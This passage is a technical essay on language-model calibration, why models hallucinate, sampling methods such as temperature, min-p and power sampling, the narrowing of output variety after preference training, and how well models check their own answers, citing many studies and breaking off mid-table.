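In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that calibration even guarantees some errors. Their proof uses a language model to judge whether texts are valid. They assume a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid ($\mathcal{V}$) or an error ($\mathcal{E}$), and a training distribution $p$ that contains only valid texts. The model $\hat p$ generates errors at rate err.

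The judge is very simple. It calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise calls it an error. To test the judge, draw half the texts from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from the errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

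$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of the texts above the threshold under the model with their total under the training distribution. Likelihood training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

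The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately:

1. Above the threshold, the judge's mistakes are errors that it calls valid. Each makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is at least twice as much.
2. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Their share of the test is half the training distribution's probability below the threshold. The model puts the same total probability there, give or take $\delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this can belong to valid texts, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest belongs to errors.

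Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge rejects them all and $\delta$ is 0. The judge is right about all the wrong dates and wrong about the true one, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

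A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But if the training text normally gives a date, the model's miscalibration $\delta$ is close to 1, and the inequality no longer rules anything out. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are inevitable for calibrated base models but not for language models in general.

For facts with no pattern, like birthdays, they show that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others never appeared. If 20% of such facts appear once among 100 million examples and the model is perfectly calibrated, their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%.

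The inequality also puts an upper limit on the judge's error rate. If a calibrated model errs 4% of the time and possible errors vastly outnumber valid texts, the judge is wrong at most about 2% of the time. But the errors in this test are drawn at random, which makes it easy, like telling photographs from white noise. Users care about the errors the model actually makes. If a model gives the same wrong birthday half the time, that date's probability is far above the threshold, so the judge classifies it as valid.

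### What reward training does to calibration

Most people use models that have also had reward training, which often damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but training on preferences between answers made the model clearly overconfident.

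Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it overconfident. Suppose its samples give answer A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, and that these are also the true chances of each being right. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling in these proportions averages 0.345, while always answering A averages 0.40. Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A. If it gets there, all its samples agree on an answer that has a 40% chance of being right. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this shift but doesn't remove the incentive.

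The same scoring makes "I don't know" a bad answer, since even a wild guess has some chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t$ = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 90%.

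It is less clear whether one reward can improve both accuracy and calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two aims require conflicting changes to a model's parameters, and report better results from training for them separately. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a single reward encourages both. If one reward can do both, the overconfidence comes from the usual choice of reward, not from reward training in general.

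### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defined two measures that later studies often use. P(True) is the probability the model gives that an answer it has sampled is correct, after being shown that answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives, from the question alone, that it will answer correctly. If 6 of 20 sampled answers to a question are correct, the ideal P(IK) is 0.3. As the title suggests, the models' estimates were mostly good, but the exceptions have turned out to matter.

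A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, but still discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. The reverse is also possible. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better.

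In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They removed 13 that were unclear, already solved or badly stated. The stated probabilities for the other 87 averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine.

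| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time. But its ranking of the problems was useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. Four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more yielded solutions, compared with five of the other 70. This evidence rests on only nine successes, several of which used linked arguments, and it concerns forecasts rather than finished proofs. The typical failure resembles the one in the proofs discussed earlier. The model found a plausible way to reduce the problem to a smaller one, and rated its chances as if it had already solved the smaller one.

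Overconfidence is milder on more ordinary questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then gave the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the narrowest range, they stated 34% on average, while the true probability from US life tables was about 10%. One explanation for this pattern is that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less than accuracy does. If so, it will be least reliable on research problems.

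Some models now do about as well as a person on a test of confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some about facts no model could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. But one volunteer is a weak baseline, and five of the models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

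Stated confidence also isn't comparable between models. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but stated 89% confidence on average.

A model often judges better once it has worked through the problem and has an answer to assess, but *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an exception in logic questions. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved them, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.34 to 0.47, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A long chain of reasoning seems to have made the answers look better supported than they were.

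### Signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence might leave out information that its internal activity contains. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity as it processes an answer to predict whether the answer is right. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one such probe told true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes detect errors better when they use internal activity from the right place in the answer, and that they can also predict the type of error a model will make.

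A probe learns from labels that come from outside the model, and it can pick up information that the model never uses when it writes a verdict. An accurate probe therefore doesn't prove that the model knows the truth and fails to say it. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes don't transfer well to tasks that need different skills. Probes that detected a general sense of truth should transfer better. On sentiment analysis, for instance, a probe trained on another task did no better than the model's ordinary output probabilities.

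*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) interprets the signals less favorably, as mostly reflecting whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Detection worked well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, when a false answer had no connection with what the model had learned about the subject. When the false answer came from a real association, such as naming the city where a scientist worked instead of the one where they were born, the probe's AUROC for Llama models dropped to between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

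## How do sampling choices shape what a model produces?

The same trained model can write a careful proof or a page of gibberish, depending on how a program samples from its probabilities. Sampling settings don't change the model's parameters, so any improvement must come from something already in those probabilities. Some improvements are large, and in one case they let a model outperform the people it learned from.

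### Temperature

Temperature is a number $\tau$ that divides every token's score before the softmax step. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} \;\propto\; p(i)^{1/\tau}$$

A model might begin a proof with "Let", "Suppose" or "Assume", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots. In both cases, the results are then rescaled to sum to 1.

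| Temperature | "Let" | "Suppose" | "Assume" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to "Let", which is greedy decoding.

Temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the possible next tokens by probability at any single step. Raising it can still ruin a text, because it increases the combined probability of the many bad tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999 and 10,000 wrong ones share the remaining 0.001 equally. At temperature 2, the right token's probability drops to about 0.24, so the program picks a wrong one about three times in four. Even at temperature 1, a text with 300 such steps has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong token.

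### Cutting off unlikely tokens

For this reason, programs often discard the least likely tokens at each step and rescale the rest. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, goes down the list from the most likely token and stops once the probabilities add up to $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

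In the example above, top-k with $k = 2$, top-p with $p = 0.9$ and min-p with a fraction of 0.2 all drop "Assume". The rules keep different sets of tokens when the model is much more or less certain. Top-k with $k = 50$ keeps 50 tokens even if only one makes sense.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* to keep text coherent at high temperatures. In one of their examples, the model has to continue a sentence about rainbows and gives the word "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ raises it only to 38.2%, because many odd tokens have to be included to reach 90%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises the probability of "light" to 80.9%.

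Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p improves both quality and diversity, but their results suggest a narrower benefit. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model Mistral 7B got 18.4% right with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at temperature 1.5. At temperature 0.7, it got 35.2% right with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. So min-p mostly helped at the higher temperature, where the model was much less accurate with either method than it was at 0.7.

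Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reviewed the rest of the evidence. The original analysis of human ratings left out a third of the scores, all for sampling without truncation. In 12 tests comparing min-p with the other methods, min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. When they reran GSM8K on a range of models and tuned each method equally, min-p's advantage largely disappeared. Nguyen's team responded with a second human study, but min-p led only at settings where its own ratings were worse than at other settings. The critics seem right that min-p isn't better in general, though it may still help someone who has to use a high temperature.

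These methods all rank tokens by the model's own probabilities, without adding any judgement about the text. Whoever chooses $k$, $p$ or the fraction decides how far down the ranking to trust the model's probabilities.

### Outplaying the players in the data

A low temperature can sometimes make a model better than its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and never saw the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated the models by having them play the chess engine Stockfish. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, and they exceeded their caps only at low temperatures.

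At temperature 1, a model that perfectly imitates a group of players makes each move as often as the group does, so its average result can't be better than the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes its choice of move something like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, a different one for each player. A model trained on all three gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the best move rises to 57%, and near zero the model almost always plays it. But if all three players make the same blunder, the model gives that blunder a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 and almost always plays it near zero.

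Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote also works if each player is an expert in some positions and moves at random in others. With 30 legal moves, one expert and one random player together give the best move a probability of about 52% and every other move less than 2%. A model that learned from an opening specialist and an endgame specialist could therefore play both parts of the game well.

In the real games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points, and most of that gain came from a few positions. This is what the theory predicts if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders.

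The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players in its training data made moves that were too similar, and the moves in that data set did vary less than those in the other two. They may be right, but they compared only three data sets. It is also possible that a small model playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500, whatever data it is trained on.

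This goes beyond the training criterion in the more demanding sense, since the output is better than the examples the model was trained to match. But the sampling procedure takes the most popular move without evaluating any, and the judgement in the result comes from many players who were each partly right. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown "just denoising of errors" and not new abstract reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists denoising as one of three ways for a model to surpass its sources, along with selecting among their skills and generalising from them.

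### Sharpening whole outputs

A chess move is only a few characters long, but a proof may run to hundreds of tokens, and the most popular next token doesn't always lead to the best proof. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, therefore apply the power to whole outputs:

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the likelihood of the complete text $x$, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\tau$. Sampling this way is different from sampling at a low temperature, though people often assume they are the same.

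Suppose a proof can start with token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4. A leads to three equally likely endings and B to only one, so the four complete proofs have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Sampling at a low temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities, giving 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so 69% of sampled proofs start with A. Whole-output sharpening squares the probabilities of complete proofs instead, giving 0.04 for each of A's three proofs and 0.16 for B's, so 57% start with B. The results differ because low temperature squares the combined probability of A's proofs, while whole-output sharpening squares each proof's probability before they are added.

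Whether whole-output sharpening is better depends on what the endings are. If A is a false start that leads to three bad continuations, it helps, just as the vote helped in chess when the blunders differed. But if A's endings are the same correct proof in three wordings and B's ending is a flawed proof, it lowers the chance of a correct proof from 60% to 43%. The method relies on correct reasoning being concentrated in a few likely texts and mistakes being spread across many.

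No program can add up the probabilities of every possible text, so Karan and Du use an approximation called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Generate a block of text (192 tokens in their experiments).
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the likelihoods of the two versions. If the rewrites come from the unmodified model, the program always accepts a likelier version, and accepts a less likely one with probability $(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^{\alpha-1}$.
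4. Repeat several times, then add the next block.

With $\alpha = 4$, a rewrite that is half as likely as the old version has a 1 in 8 chance of replacing it. The experiments drew rewrites from the model at a low temperature, so the rule needed an extra correction. With ten rewrites per block, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes an approximation that cuts the delay more than tenfold.

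Karan and Du compared the method with reward training on mathematics problems. These are their percentages of correct answers for two small models:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole-output sharpening | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
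| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Sampling with no new training and no answer key comes close to reward training on mathematics and beats it on code. But ordinary low-temperature sampling provides most of the improvement, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen on mathematics. Reward training was also a weak baseline for Phi, since it hardly improved the model's mathematics and made its code worse.

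The method probably doesn't work for the reason its inventors gave. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these samplers don't get near $\pi_\alpha$ with a realistic amount of computation. Karan and Du's version behaves like a hill-climbing algorithm, which accepts a rewrite only if it is likelier. A faster variant keeps 64 drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones, but in one run the 64 final drafts had only six distinct beginnings. Talwar and colleagues recovered most of this variant's gains with a simpler procedure that periodically keeps and duplicates the likeliest partial drafts. They also trained models to match $\pi_\alpha$ much more closely, but the further gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks.

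So the useful step seems to be picking likely drafts, which is odd given that the likeliest translation of a sentence was so often empty. One difference is that these programs choose among drafts the model actually wrote, and the model would almost never write an empty proof. In Karan and Du's experiments, the chosen answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary ones, and a moderate $\alpha$ of 4 gave the best results. Likelihood looks like a fair guide for choosing between typical drafts, but a poor guide if a program maximizes it without limit.

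Whole-output sharpening comes closer to judgement than temperature does, because it uses the likelihood of a finished text to revise how the text began. But the standard is still likelihood, so the method favours a wrong answer with high likelihood over a correct one with low likelihood. This matters more when a program takes a vote among many samples. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that repeated samples can settle on a stable but incorrect consensus. Suppose 60% of a model's samples are right on one question and 55% on another, so that a vote gets both right. If sharpening changes these shares to 98% and 45%, more samples are correct on average, but the vote now gets the second question wrong.

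### Does a higher temperature make outputs more novel?

Sharpening makes outputs more reliable but less varied, so one might expect a high temperature to do the reverse. People sometimes call temperature the creativity parameter for this reason. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* by giving Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated the stories, judging novelty by comparing each one with the story from greedy decoding.

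In a small study of stories generated by one model from one prompt, raising the temperature by 1 raised novelty ratings by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and made the stories harder to follow, by about 0.24 points. It had no clear effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences connected. High-temperature stories were also not much further in measured meaning than low-temperature ones from the greedy story, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The raters agreed only moderately about novelty, but an effect this weak is still hard to reconcile with calling temperature the "creativity parameter".

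Different models also give similar answers to the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They converted every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of the combinations of model and request they report, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

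Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but question what the similarity scores mean. Jiang's team used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, which score only about 0.11. Two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. So a high score often reflects a shared topic and style. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs with different ideas, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

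A harder problem is that neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Writers have used rivers as a metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and a model that copied human writing perfectly would often do the same. Of the answers Jiang's team shared from 43 models, 90% used a river. If 90% of people would too, the models are only reproducing a pattern in their data. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them because the team suspected that language models had written most of them.

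### How training on preferences reduces variety

Comparing models before and after preference training avoids the need for human answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on example answers preserved diversity and training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, a model's answers all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, is zero for these questions whether the answers are right or wrong.

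One likely cause is that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which researchers call typicality bias. The training formula shows how this would reduce variety. The model that maximises reward minus the penalty for drift is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward has one part for quality, $q(y)$, and another for familiarity, which we can represent by $c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Substituting gives

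$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, this is exactly whole-output sharpening, with $\alpha = 1 + c/\beta$. For example, if a model tells four equally funny jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time and $\alpha$ is 4, the shares become 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%. The model almost stops telling the last joke, even though the raters found it as funny as the others. Talwar and colleagues use the same identity to sharpen a model on purpose, by making the log-likelihood its reward.

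*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a report on a joke-writing system, cites a 2023 study in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25.

The formula also suggests why raising the temperature is a poor remedy. Training has sharpened the distribution over whole jokes, but a higher temperature flattens the distribution over each token. This brings back the rarer jokes but also makes misspellings and incoherent sentences more likely.

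### Asking for variety

Changing the prompt works better, up to a point. Schaeffer et al. (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics with several prompts, including one that said the model was a poet known for startling imagery. Changing the prompt raised the variety within each model by about two thirds, on one measure of how many directions the answers varied in. Under the most effective prompts, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, excluding answers too unclear to classify. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase was not statistically significant.

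Verbalized sampling asks the model for a distribution instead of a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program then draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. This can help because a model that nearly always gives the same joke when asked for one has to produce others when asked for five.

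The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not contribute much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers at once, or slightly worse. On one set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o scored 93% for coverage with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model scored 92% and 94%, respectively.

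It does seem to matter that a program, rather than the model, makes the random draw. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that these models can't make the draw accurately themselves. In one of its test prompts, the researchers tell a model that it produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution, and ask it to do better. A model that can describe the right distribution but doesn't follow it has a standard that its outputs fail to meet. Verbalized sampling uses that standard, so of all these methods it has the best claim to add some judgement. But it relies on the model's estimate of how common each answer should be, which is weak evidence of how good the answers are.

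Another approach adds randomness before the model starts writing. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question. A program that samples one token at a time makes its random choices as it goes, so the model has to keep many possible punchlines open while it writes the question.

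"Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap" tests this on small artificial tasks with the same structure. In one, the model learns a network of parents and children and has to name two children followed by the parent they share. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Each training example began with a meaningless random string. After training, a new random string was enough to get a new output, even with greedy decoding, and this often worked as well as or better than sampling at a normal temperature.

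Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why meaningless strings work so well, but they suggest that a string may commit the model to one plan at the start. Their tasks are far simpler than writing jokes, and the model needs special training to use the strings. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a prompting method, String Seed of Thought, that supplies random strings only when the model is answering. With either method, a random string contains no information about which outputs are good, so the model must rely on what it has learned to make the new outputs valid.

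### Choosing from a varied set

Varied samples are most useful when something can pick out the best ones. *PRISM* (2026) notes that when samples keep returning to the same few answers, rare but better ones become harder to find. The joke-writing system mentioned above first generates a varied set of jokes, then chooses one using a model of what audiences prefer.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well models choose among answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and models prompted to act as judges. The scores agreed noticeably less with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed with each other. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the differences between average ratings of nearly equal answers are mostly noise, which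 even an excellent judge couldn't predict. But preference-trained models tend to produce sets of competent, similar answers, so an automatic judge would most often have to make these same comparisons.

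## How well can a model check its own answers?

The model that generated a set of samples is the most convenient judge of them. The usual argument for relying on its judgment is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is much truer of some tasks than others.

### When checking is easier than producing

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, there are 1,920 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, and few look promising. The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which takes a few seconds to check: 8 ÷ 3 is 2⅔, so the bracket is ⅓, and 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24. Similarly, anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid by looking at each row, column and box, but filling it in may take many false starts.

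Only some plans are much easier to check than to write. A program can check a plan for stacking blocks just by following the steps and seeing whether each one is possible. Checking a plan for opening a restaurant requires predicting what customers and landlords will do, which is most of what makes the plan hard to write. Checking a fact may be no easier than recalling it, because knowing whether a chemist was born in Lyon seems to take the same knowledge as naming the birthplace.

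Essays have no agreed test, but a reader can often see that a paragraph is bad without being able to write a better one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes this as a separate, aesthetic advantage of judging over writing, since people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone reproduce it.

A check that is easy for a program can be hard for a language model. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati argue that a task's computational difficulty should hardly affect how well a model performs if it works by something like approximate retrieval. Such a model could be better at solving a type of puzzle than at checking solutions to it if its training text contained many solved puzzles of that type but few graded solutions.

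### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage by filtering a model's outputs. Let $f$ be the model that generates answers and $g$ the model that judges them. $J(f)$ is the true average quality of the answers, such as the share that are right. The judge gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from reweighting the answers in this way:

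$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an answer the judge accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The gap is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, a positive gap means that the model's verdicts contain information about quality that it didn't use when it wrote the answers.

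Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 24 right and 14 wrong, so 63% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between that and the original 30% is 33 percentage points. Now suppose the judge shares many of the generator's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers. It accepts 24 right and 42 wrong, so only 36% of the accepted answers are right and the gap drops to 6 points.

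The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The better judge multiplies the odds by 4 and the worse one by 4/3. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged.

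A judge's accuracy can be misleading. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 95% accurate but adds nothing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

The example also assumes that all problems are equally hard, which matters if a program keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. If the model always solves 30% of the problems and always fails the rest, even a perfect judge can't raise the share solved and can only identify which answers the user should ignore.

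### How the gap varies with size and task

Song and colleagues tested only base models, so a positive gap would count as judging beyond the training criterion in the weakest sense. They sampled 128 answers to each problem and had the same model judge each answer once.

Nearly all the ways of judging gave the smallest models no gain on mathematics problems, although these models could solve some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap showed no clear trend with size, partly because a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement. In the example above, it would be 33/70, or 47%. When the models reasoned before giving a score out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount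 of computation used in training.

The type of task mattered at least as much. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model got 41% right, and filtering added less than 1 percentage point. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, the same model got 9% right, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku, even though the solutions are easy to check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text shows people checking mathematics but not sudoku, so a model has to be large enough to work out how to check a grid. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model's standards come largely from its training data.

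Davidson and colleagues found that checking a fact can be easier than recalling it, although the trivia result seems to suggest otherwise. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to accept the true statement and reject a false one before they could answer a question about the fact unaided. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also retained the ability to check the earlier facts better than the ability to recall them.

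GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order when tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor check the most obscure facts, could check but not recall some that people had written about more, and could do both for those written about most.

The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements, while Song's team had each model judge its own mistakes. A model that has learned a fact imprecisely may well reject a wrong answer from another source, but its own wrong answer usually results from that same imprecise learning.

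Davidson and colleagues also replaced each invented fact with a new version and continued training. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new and old answers. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer was now false. In this case at least, their checking looks more like a test of familiarity than of truth.

### Early failures of self-correction

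A model that can check its answers should be able to improve them by reviewing them. Several studies in 2023 reported such gains, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model then revised only its wrong answers, so it couldn't make a right one worse. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

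Huang and colleagues then removed the help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review. They repeated the review once more. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
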